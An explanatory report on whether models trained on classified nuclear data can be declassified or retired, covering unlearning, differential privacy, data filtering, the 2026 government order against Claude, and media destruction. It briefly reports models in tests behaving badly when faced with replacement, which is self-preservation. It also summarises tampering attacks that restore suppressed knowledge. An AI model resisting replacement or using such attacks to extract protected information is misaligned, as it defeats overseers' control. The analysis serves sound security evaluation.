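The Kyl-Lott reviews began because agencies had released classified nuclear information by mistake. In 1995 President Clinton ordered the automatic declassification of most historical records more than 25 years old. Agencies released boxes of them without reading every page, and some pages contained Restricted Data or Formerly Restricted Data, which the order did not cover. In 1998 Congress passed a law, named after Senators Jon Kyl and Trent Lott, that required a plan to prevent such releases. In 1999 it extended the reviews to records already on the open shelves. William Burr of the National Security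 Archive reported in 2006 that reviewers had surveyed more than 200 million pages and withdrawn 6,640, at a cost of about $3,300 per withdrawn page. Most of the withdrawn pages contained Formerly Restricted Data.

That is roughly one page in 30,000. At the same rate, a training set of 15,000 supposedly unclassified reports, each 20 pages long, would contain ten such pages, and a weapons laboratory's files would probably contain many more. An archivist who finds such a page can take it off the shelf, but a laboratory that had already published a model trained on it could neither recall the weights nor remove the page's contents from them.

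### Unlearning

Unlearning methods try to change a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain documents. The ideal is a model that nobody could tell apart from one retrained from scratch without them. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, give the standard definition. Training involves chance, such as the order of the documents, so each procedure can produce many slightly different models. For every set R of possible weights, the definition requires

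Pr[retrained model in R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[unlearned model in R] + δ

and the same with the two models swapped. If ε and δ are both zero, the two procedures produce every possible model with the same probability.

A method could meet this definition and still leave the secret in the model. If 300 reports restate a finding and a laboratory removes the influence of one, the result should match a model trained on the other 299, which would also contain the finding. Triantafillou and colleagues call this kind of removal "untraining" and reserve "unlearning" for removing the whole concept. A laboratory trying to remove a secret needs to remove the whole concept, so it must either find all 300 reports or use a method that generalises from a few examples, and those examples do not determine exactly what the method should remove.

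Most published tests don't check either definition. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, complain that benchmarks reward a model for not disclosing something, without comparing it to a retrained one. When researchers look harder, the knowledge usually comes back. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, applied eight unlearning methods to an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model. The target was a set of biology topics that stand in for bioweapons knowledge, tested with four-option questions, so guessing scores about 25 per cent. They then attacked each model by altering its weights or its internal activations. These are four of the eight results:

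| Method | Score after unlearning | Score after the strongest tampering | Fluency (original model: 78%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 71% | 78% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 66% | 76% |
| RMU | 26% | 57% | 68% |
| ELM | 24% | 71% | 76% |
| TAR | 28% | 36% | 12% |

TAR resisted the attacks best, but the resulting model could barely write. For seven of the eight methods, the strongest attack restored the score to between 57 and 71 per cent. Che and colleagues report that 16 steps of fine-tuning can undo the best methods.

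*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) found much the same with scientific abstracts and computer code. The original model scored 78.9 per cent on the material to be forgotten, and unlearning cut that to as little as 58.2 per cent. Retraining for one pass on that text brought the score back to about 77 per cent for two of the unlearning methods. The researchers found it extremely hard to make a model forget permanently while leaving the rest of it intact, though one case looked like it.

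The attacker in the second experiment already had the deleted text, whereas a foreign government would not have the secret reports. But in *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) suppressed a model's biology knowledge with circuit breaking, another name for representation rerouting, then fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles, and the suppression quickly wore off. The articles were not about the suppressed topics, so most of the knowledge that returned must have been in the weights all along.

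A laboratory would also need evidence to show a reviewer. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, compare the original and unlearned models on the same text, averaging over its tokens:

gap = average of (log p_original − log p_unlearned)

A large gap on the deleted documents and a gap near zero on everything else would suggest the method affected only the documents it was meant to delete. Eleven methods were scored on this and on three other tests: how much the model forgot, how much it kept, and whether an outsider could tell what had been deleted. None passed all four, and three failed only because they damaged the model's other knowledge.

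The paper's remedy improves the scores by having the *original* model draft each answer and rejecting drafts with a large gap. This might suit a company that answers deletion requests and keeps its model on its own servers, but a weapons laboratory could not publish such a system because it would include the classified model.

### Parts that come off

Deleting an adapter leaves the base model as publishable as it was when it arrived, but the base model contains nothing learned from the archive.

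*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) describes an approach in between, a model built from "experts", which are blocks of weights that different data owners train separately. Each owner starts with a copy of the same public model and trains one block on private documents, keeping all the other weights frozen. A router then selects which experts process each token. The full version has eight experts and 37 billion weights. Removing the expert trained on news made the model worse at writing news but left it about as good at most other things.

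The researchers say that removing an expert guarantees the removal of its data, which follows from the design if no other weights depend on that data. An optional step for improving the router appears to break this condition. In this step, an owner trains a small program on the private documents, uses it to pick similar public ones, and then tunes the router entries for all the experts together. If an expert is later removed, the remaining entries would still contain a faint trace of it. A laboratory that wanted the full guarantee would have to skip this step or redo it without the secret expert.

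A laboratory could use this design to train one expert on unclassified engineering reports and another on Restricted Data, then publish the model without the second. The expert trained on Restricted Data would still pose the same declassification problem. Shi and colleagues tried to extract 10,000 mathematics documents from the expert trained on them and recovered 1.6 per cent, compared with 0.1 per cent from a model that was not trained on them. With the expert inside the full model, they recovered 0.7 per cent. Those rates are low, but a rate of 1.6 per cent would amount to 240 out of 15,000 reports. Shi and colleagues recommend training the expert with differential privacy if the data is sensitive.

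### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any single document can affect the finished model. Take two training sets, D and D′, that are identical except that D has one extra document. A training method M is differentially private if, for every set R of possible models,

Pr[M(D) in R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) in R] + δ

and the same with D and D′ swapped. With ε at 0.1 and δ at practically zero, no outcome is more than about 1.1 times as likely with the document as without it. Unlike a failed attempt to extract something, this is a mathematical guarantee that also covers attacks nobody has invented yet.

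The guarantee weakens when a fact appears in several documents. Remove the first and the probability changes by a factor of at most e^ε. Remove the second and it can change by e^ε again. After k documents the limit is

e^ε × e^ε × ... × e^ε = e^(kε)

so the protection for the fact is roughly kε instead of ε. For a finding in 300 reports, an ε of 0.1 becomes 30, and the limit is a factor of about ten trillion, which is no protection at all. The model may leak far less than the limit allows, but the guarantee no longer says so.

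Google's VaultGemma, released in September 2025, is a model with a billion weights, trained from scratch using differential privacy with ε at 2 and δ at about one in ten billion. Google found no sign that it had memorised its training text, but put its abilities at about the level of ordinary models from five years earlier. The guarantee covers single passages of 1,024 tokens, and a 20-page report would fill about ten of them. For k passages, the δ term grows to about k · e^((k−1)ε) · δ. With VaultGemma's settings this passes 1 at the twelfth passage, and a probability limit above 1 rules out nothing, so two such reports on the same subject could be enough to exhaust the guarantee.

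Google warns that the model may retain facts that appear in many passages, and in a weapons archive those may be the most important secrets.

### Distilling into a fresh model

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) started with small models that had learned both English and Korean, and tried to remove the Korean. They trained a teacher on English alone, then trained two students to match its outputs, one starting from the bilingual model and the other from random weights. Both ended up behaving almost exactly like the teacher. But when the researchers then trained them on Korean text, the formerly bilingual student relearned the language quickly, while the other learned it about as slowly as the teacher did. The same happened with arithmetic.

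A laboratory has no clean teacher, so the researchers also tried an ordinary unlearned model in that role. A fresh student again kept the wanted abilities and was much slower to relearn the unwanted ones. To save computing time, they tried starting the student from a damaged copy of the unlearned model:

starting weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × noise

where α sets how much of the old model to discard and β the strength of the noise. At its best, this resisted relearning as well as a model trained on perfectly filtered data, for 60 to 80 per cent of the computing cost. But at an α of 0.6, the student still starts with 40 per cent of every classified weight. A reviewer would be much more comfortable with a full reset, or with a public base model that has never been near the archive.

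These students also learned from the teacher's probabilities. To release a student model, the laboratory would have to train it on written answers, which an officer can read, and start from a different base model than the teacher's to reduce the risk of subliminal learning. If the teacher produces 50,000 answers and one officer can check 200 a day, the check would take 250 working days, and the collection as a whole would still need a review for compilation. The laboratory would in effect have written an unclassified textbook, and the student would contain little information about weapons beyond that textbook and public sources.

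### Filtering before training

O'Brien and colleagues filtered unwanted knowledge out of the training data instead of removing it from a trained model. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their stricter filter dropped any document that contained at least two terms from a list of biology words, which removed about 8 per cent of the main training set. A less strict version sent some of the suspect documents to a second program that checked their subject matter. The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests.

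The models trained on filtered data had no hidden knowledge of the filtered topics to recover, so fine-tuning them on Wikipedia did not raise their scores on those topics. They also resisted 10,000 steps of training on 305 million tokens about the topics, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. The researchers suspect that filtering works well for exact technical knowledge, which comes from relatively few documents, and less well for general tendencies such as rudeness.

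This result is encouraging because classified facts are mostly exact technical knowledge. But web text contains only a little biology for the filter to drop, whereas the filter would drop most of a weapons archive. The filtered models could answer questions about the missing topics when the prompt included the relevant passage, so a laboratory could publish a filtered model and keep the secret reports in a retrieval system for people with clearances. The published model might still infer a secret without those reports.

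### What a reviewer could accept

A classification officer can read everything in a 20-page report but can see only some of the answers a model could give. If 10,000 attempts to get a secret out all fail, the officer can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 3 in 10,000 attempts of that kind would succeed. A foreign intelligence service with the weights could make a million attempts, and at that rate up to 300 of them could succeed. It would also choose different attempts from the officer's. O'Brien and colleagues concede that their attacks give only a lower limit on what a determined attacker could achieve.

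The bilingual student's outputs matched those of a model that knew no Korean, so even perfect answers would not prove that the knowledge was gone. The officer would need to alter the weights and try to bring it back. A reasonable test would be to retrain the model on 50 of 100 removed secrets and ask about the other 50. If the model recovered those too, the information was probably still there. If it did not, the officer would have some evidence of removal, but only for the 100 listed secrets. A conclusion that the model reached by combining reports might not be on any list.

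A passing review also would not stay valid for long. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the department can refuse to re-review material it has reviewed in the past two years. That is sensible for paper, but methods for extracting knowledge from models could improve considerably in that time. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) adds that tests on a model cannot show that knowledge is gone from connected document stores, or that it will stay gone after the next update.

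Meeting the formal definition of unlearning would be better evidence, but checking this means comparing many unlearned models with many models retrained without the secret documents. A laboratory that could do this retraining would do better to release one of the retrained models.

The remaining option is to review the training records. If they show that every document, base model, reward model and synthetic answer that shaped the weights was unclassified, the officer can conclude that no secret went in and doesn't have to prove that the model contains none. The officer must still consider whether the information is classified as a compilation and what the model might infer from it, but reviewing a book raises the same questions.

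### A model that might qualify

Some models trained on Restricted Data could pass this kind of review. For example, a laboratory might train an adapter for a public base model using only 2,000 laser fusion reports. If the department later declassified the subject and released all the reports in full, anyone could use them to train nearly the same adapter, so keeping the laboratory's version secret would protect almost nothing.

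If the reports were not released in full, and reviewers blacked out one paragraph in each of 50 reports, the adapter still learned from the missing paragraphs. It could also have absorbed secrets through model selection or a reward model. If engineers trained eight versions and kept the one that did best on a classified test, their choice added at most three bits of information, which is negligible. A reward model trained on classified conversations could have added far more.

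The officer would also have to consider whether the adapter can produce information that isn't in the reports. Under the regulations, the director of the Office of Classification may classify new information in a subject the department has already declassified, unless that information is widely available to the public. An adapter that connects results from 2,000 reports might produce such information, but so might a graduate student who reads them all, and the department released the reports anyway.

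The laboratory would often find it simpler to train a new adapter on the released versions of the documents, without the blacked-out paragraphs. The department could then base its decision on the list of released documents, and nobody would have to interpret the weights. For a model of Chandler's size, the training might take a day or two of computer time. Declassifying the old weights makes more sense for a large model that took months to train.

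## Retiring a classified model: the 2026 order against Claude and the rules for destroying secret media

A model that fails a declassification review stays classified even after it becomes outdated, so its operator eventually has to destroy it, store it or keep running it. No public account describes anyone retiring a model trained on Restricted Data. The nearest case is the US government's attempt in 2026 to remove Claude, an ordinary commercial model, from its systems.

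### The order to stop using Claude

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in March 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using versions built for national security work. *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* (Ma, 2026) reports that Claude was the only AI model authorised in classified settings until early 2026. Anthropic's terms prohibited using it for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted a contract that allowed all lawful uses, and on 24 February he gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply the model. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) notes that these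 threats were hard to reconcile, since one treats the company as a danger and the other as essential.

Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced the supply chain designation the same day, as Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026) reported. Trump allowed six months for the phase-out. On 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove the products "as soon as practical" and within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

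Meanwhile, the military kept using Claude in the war on Iran, where it helped to identify targets. In mid-March, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer said it would take more than a month to start moving those operations to another model (Bloomberg, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026). The Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to find and remove every Anthropic product by 1 September (the Taiwanese site TechNews, *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早*, 2026). The 180-day deadline passed on 2 September. Eight days later, Under Secretary Emil Michael told reporters that about a tenth of the classified work still had to move and would do so by the end of the month, so the department had either extended its deadline or missed it.

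Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two different laws. The California court temporarily blocked the measures in March and ruled in August that they were "illegal and baseless" retaliation for the company's public criticism. In April, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation, and on 25 September it upheld that designation by two votes to one. Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the full court on 13 October, and the case was still open in November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its systems for now. MeriTalk reported that, after the first round of rulings, other agencies could work with the company while the litigation continued.

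The courts also differed on how dangerous the company was. The California judge found it undisputed that Anthropic has no access to Claude once the model runs in a national security system. The Washington majority thought the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design", as quoted in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026). Both views can be right if the worry is about later versions, because a supplier that cannot reach an installed copy still decides what goes into the next one. A laboratory could avoid that risk by never accepting an update, but its model would become outdated.

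In a separate dispute, the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models for all users, and they returned on 1 July, according to an October 2026 account in the legal publication Lawfare. A laboratory using them through Anthropic's servers would have lost access for 19 days, while a copy on an isolated network could technically have kept running.

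### What the weapons laboratories did

When the order came, Claude was available across Lawrence Livermore, which has nearly 10,000 scientists and researchers, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026). NNSA had also worked with Anthropic on the nuclear classifier. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) quotes what seems to be NNSA's only public response, an email to a trade newsletter saying that the Department of Energy was "reviewing all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology". Nobody has published the result of that review, and it is not known whether Livermore switched Claude off or whether work on the classifier stopped. The order did not affect OpenAI's o3 on the Venado supercomputer.

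As far as is publicly known, the government had not trained any of these copies on secrets, so removing them mostly meant replacing software. Staff had to find the programs that called Claude, connect them to another model and test them again. They also had to deal with logs, because the national security version of Claude records a risk score for each prompt, which Anthropic cannot see. On a classified network, that log would remain after the model was removed, and the government would be responsible for it. The documents Claude had read were stored separately, and a new model could read them the next day.

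If the Pentagon had trained Claude on those documents, a replacement would have needed new training and tests within the same 180 days. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had repeatedly offered to help with the removal, but only employees with clearances could have worked on the trained copies.

Michael drew a different lesson from the dispute. He told Vincent that relying on one model had been a mistake and that the department should have several. That is good advice for models that only read documents, but each extra model trained on nuclear weapons data is another classified object that someone will have to guard and eventually destroy.

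Taking a tool away can also lead staff to use it privately. One official told Vincent that they paid for Claude themselves and finished work in 20 minutes at home that would take four hours on government systems. The official did not say what the work was. An engineer who did the same with a weapons problem would be disclosing Restricted Data to a commercial service.

### Destroying the storage

The Department of Energy's AI policy applies its existing orders on "protecting, and disposing of data" to anything used to train a model, but it names no method for destroying weights. The methods that exist were written for storage devices, and they work on any file. The general federal guidelines, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguish clearing a device, which defeats ordinary recovery software, from purging it, which defeats a well-equipped laboratory, and from destroying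 it, which also makes the device unusable. For classified material, the National Security Agency's manual is stricter:

| Where the weights are | What the operator does |
|---|---|
| Working memory of a computer or AI chip | Removes all power, including backup batteries |
| Magnetic tape | Demagnetises it with an approved machine, or burns or shreds it |
| Magnetic hard drive | Demagnetises it and then damages the platters, or grinds or burns it |
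| Solid-state drive | Grinds it into particles about 2 millimetres across, or burns it |

Deleting a file usually removes only the entry that records where the file is and leaves the data itself in place. Overwriting is unreliable on a solid-state drive because the drive moves data between cells to even out wear and keeps some cells that the user cannot reach.

The 2-millimetre rule deserves a second look for small models. Dense flash memory holds about 15 gigabits per square millimetre, so a fragment 2 millimetres square could hold

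15 × 4 = 60 gigabits, or 7.5 gigabytes

Almost 90 copies of the 84-megabyte adapter described earlier would fit on it. Reading a broken chip would be extremely difficult, and drives normally spread a file over several chips. Still, a laboratory with a very sensitive adapter might prefer to burn the drive.

Physical destruction is also awkward on a supercomputer because the storage system splits each large file across many drives that hold other people's work too. The laboratory cannot destroy all those drives to retire one model, so it would have to delete the file, keep the drives inside the classified network, and destroy them when they wear out. Encrypting each model with its own key from the beginning would help. Once staff destroy every copy of the key, any forgotten backup becomes unreadable unless someone can break the encryption. That works only if nobody ever saved an unencrypted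 copy.

### Finding the copies

Training leaves behind many versions of the model because the program regularly saves checkpoints, snapshots from which it can resume after a crash. Besides the weights, a checkpoint often includes running averages of the loss gradients, which are also derived from the secret text.

Federated training multiplies the files. Suppose that three laboratories complete eight rounds and delete nothing. Each round produces three locally trained sets of weights, which exist both at the laboratory and on the server, and one average, which exists on the server and at all three laboratories:

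8 × (3 × 2 + 1 × 4) = 80 copies

Backing up everything once brings the total to 160 copies, not counting checkpoints saved within each round. The copies contain 32 different sets of weights, any of which might reveal something the final model does not. An engineer may also have extracted an adapter, merged it into a base model, or compressed the result to run on a smaller machine.

Checksums help find exact duplicates but not converted copies. Converting weights from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers changes almost the whole file but preserves most of what the model learned in training. The inventory therefore needs to record which model each file came from. It should also list any models distilled from the original, since these may remain after every copy of the original is destroyed.

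### The Los Alamos disks that never existed

An inventory can also list items that don't exist. In July 2004 Los Alamos reported that two classified disks were missing from its weapons physics division. The director, Peter Nanos, stopped almost all work at the laboratory within days, partly because a laser had injured a student's eye. Some work stayed suspended for months.

In January 2005 the Department of Energy announced that the disks had never existed. Staff had only entered bar codes for them in the inventory. The government cut the University of California's fee for managing the laboratory by about two-thirds. Congress's auditors later reported estimates of the shutdown's cost ranging from about $120 million to $370 million.

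The laboratory could hardly have ignored the entries, because four years earlier two real hard drives with nuclear weapons data had disappeared from a Los Alamos vault and turned up behind a photocopier. Without a reliable inventory, an investigator cannot tell a clerical error from a theft and has to treat both as theft. The Wen Ho Lee investigation was easier in this respect, because computer logs showed that his tapes had existed.

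Model training could easily produce phantom files of this kind. A program might write "checkpoint saved at step 4,000" in its log just before the disk fills and the save fails. Years later, someone retiring the model would find 40 log entries and 39 files. The Chandler team had trouble saving its models reliably, so the problem is realistic. A laboratory could avoid it by adding a checkpoint to the inventory only after a second program has opened the file and computed its checksum, and by recording failed saves as failures. When someone destroys a copy, a witness should sign for that specific entry.

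### Keeping a model as a record

The laboratory may not be allowed to destroy everything. Under federal records law, an agency needs approval from the National Archives, usually through a standing schedule, before it disposes of records. The law defines records by what they document, whatever their form, so weights that helped officials reach a decision might well qualify. Under Department of Energy policy, prompts and answers may be federal records, and staff must manage the information in a model under the same rules. The policy does not specify whether the weights themselves are a record. Destroying 159 copies and keeping one would normally satisfy both the duty to destroy and the duty to preserve records.

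Keeping that copy has a practical use in weapons work. The directors of the three laboratories assess the American stockpile every year, and a warhead can remain in service for decades. If a flaw appears in 2045, engineers may want to know why their predecessors dismissed a warning in 2028, and if a model helped them dismiss it, its weights are part of the explanation.

Even with the weights, engineers may not be able to reproduce an answer. They would also need the prompt, the retrieved documents, the software, its settings and any random numbers used to pick tokens. Even then, a new chip may add numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. On a machine that keeps four digits, adding 0.4 to 1,000 twice gives 1,000, because each sum is rounded down. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 1,000 + 0.8 rounds up to 1,001. If two possible next words are almost tied, this kind of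 difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer depends on that word.

It would be safer never to let an assessment depend on a model's answer alone. If engineers check each important claim against a document or an ordinary simulation, and keep a record of the check, a later reader can follow the reasoning without running the model.

A model with 70 billion weights fits on a small drive, so storage costs little, but the drive has to be protected indefinitely because Restricted Data has no expiry date. If vault space, inspections and cleared staff cost C a year, and money set aside earns a return of r after inflation, paying for them forever requires C / r up front. With invented figures of $150,000 a year and 3 per cent, that is $5 million. If a model takes two days to train, the laboratory might do better to delete the weights and archive the documents and settings,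 which it has to guard anyway. It could then retrain the model if needed, though the result would be slightly different. If training took months, keeping the weights may be cheaper.

Anthropic, by contrast, committed in November 2025 to preserving, for at least as long as the company exists, the weights of every model it releases publicly or uses heavily inside the company. Its reasons were that some users value particular models, researchers can still learn from old ones, models in tests had sometimes behaved badly when faced with replacement, and models might have morally relevant preferences or experiences.

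The promise need not conflict with a laboratory's duty to destroy secret copies. Anthropic would keep the original, and the laboratory could destroy the version it had trained on weapons data, which was never released to the public. Anthropic's later constitution for Claude also allows exceptions, such as legal requirements. But the welfare argument for preserving a model's weights could also apply to the trained version, which may behave quite differently from the original. A laboratory could address that concern by archiving one copy in a vault, but it would have to guard the copy and could not give it to Anthropic for safekeeping.

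### Running an old model

Doing nothing is the easiest choice, at least at first. A licensed copy on an isolated machine keeps working after the company retires the model from its public service, but the company will probably stop repairing it. People outside may then publish a new way to get past the model's safeguards, and an employee could use it to reach information they have no need to know. Network isolation only keeps outsiders out, so it would not prevent this.

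The company may have fixed the weakness in its latest model, but the laboratory's adapter was trained for the old base model and does not fit the new one. The laboratory can patch the surrounding software and add filters. For a deeper repair, it would have to retrain the old weights itself, with fewer and fewer people who remember how they were made.

The chips that run the model will also wear out. Moving the weights to new chips should be easier than moving a large simulation code, because the weights file is mostly plain numbers and the program that runs it is short. A closed model is harder to move because the company may have written that program for particular chips and kept the source code. The laboratory would then need spare parts, the source code, or a cleared engineer from the company.

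When the laboratory wants a better model, it can train the successor on the original documents or on the old model's answers. The answers are tidier, but they pass on the old model's mistakes and leave out anything nobody asked about. Training on the documents avoids both problems and gives officials a chance to remove reports that have since moved to a more restricted group.

Either way, the laboratory now has two classified models. It has to run both for a while to check that the new one still does everything the old one did well, and then decide again what to do with the old one. If it replaced its model every 18 months, it would train 20 models over the 30 years a warhead might be in service.
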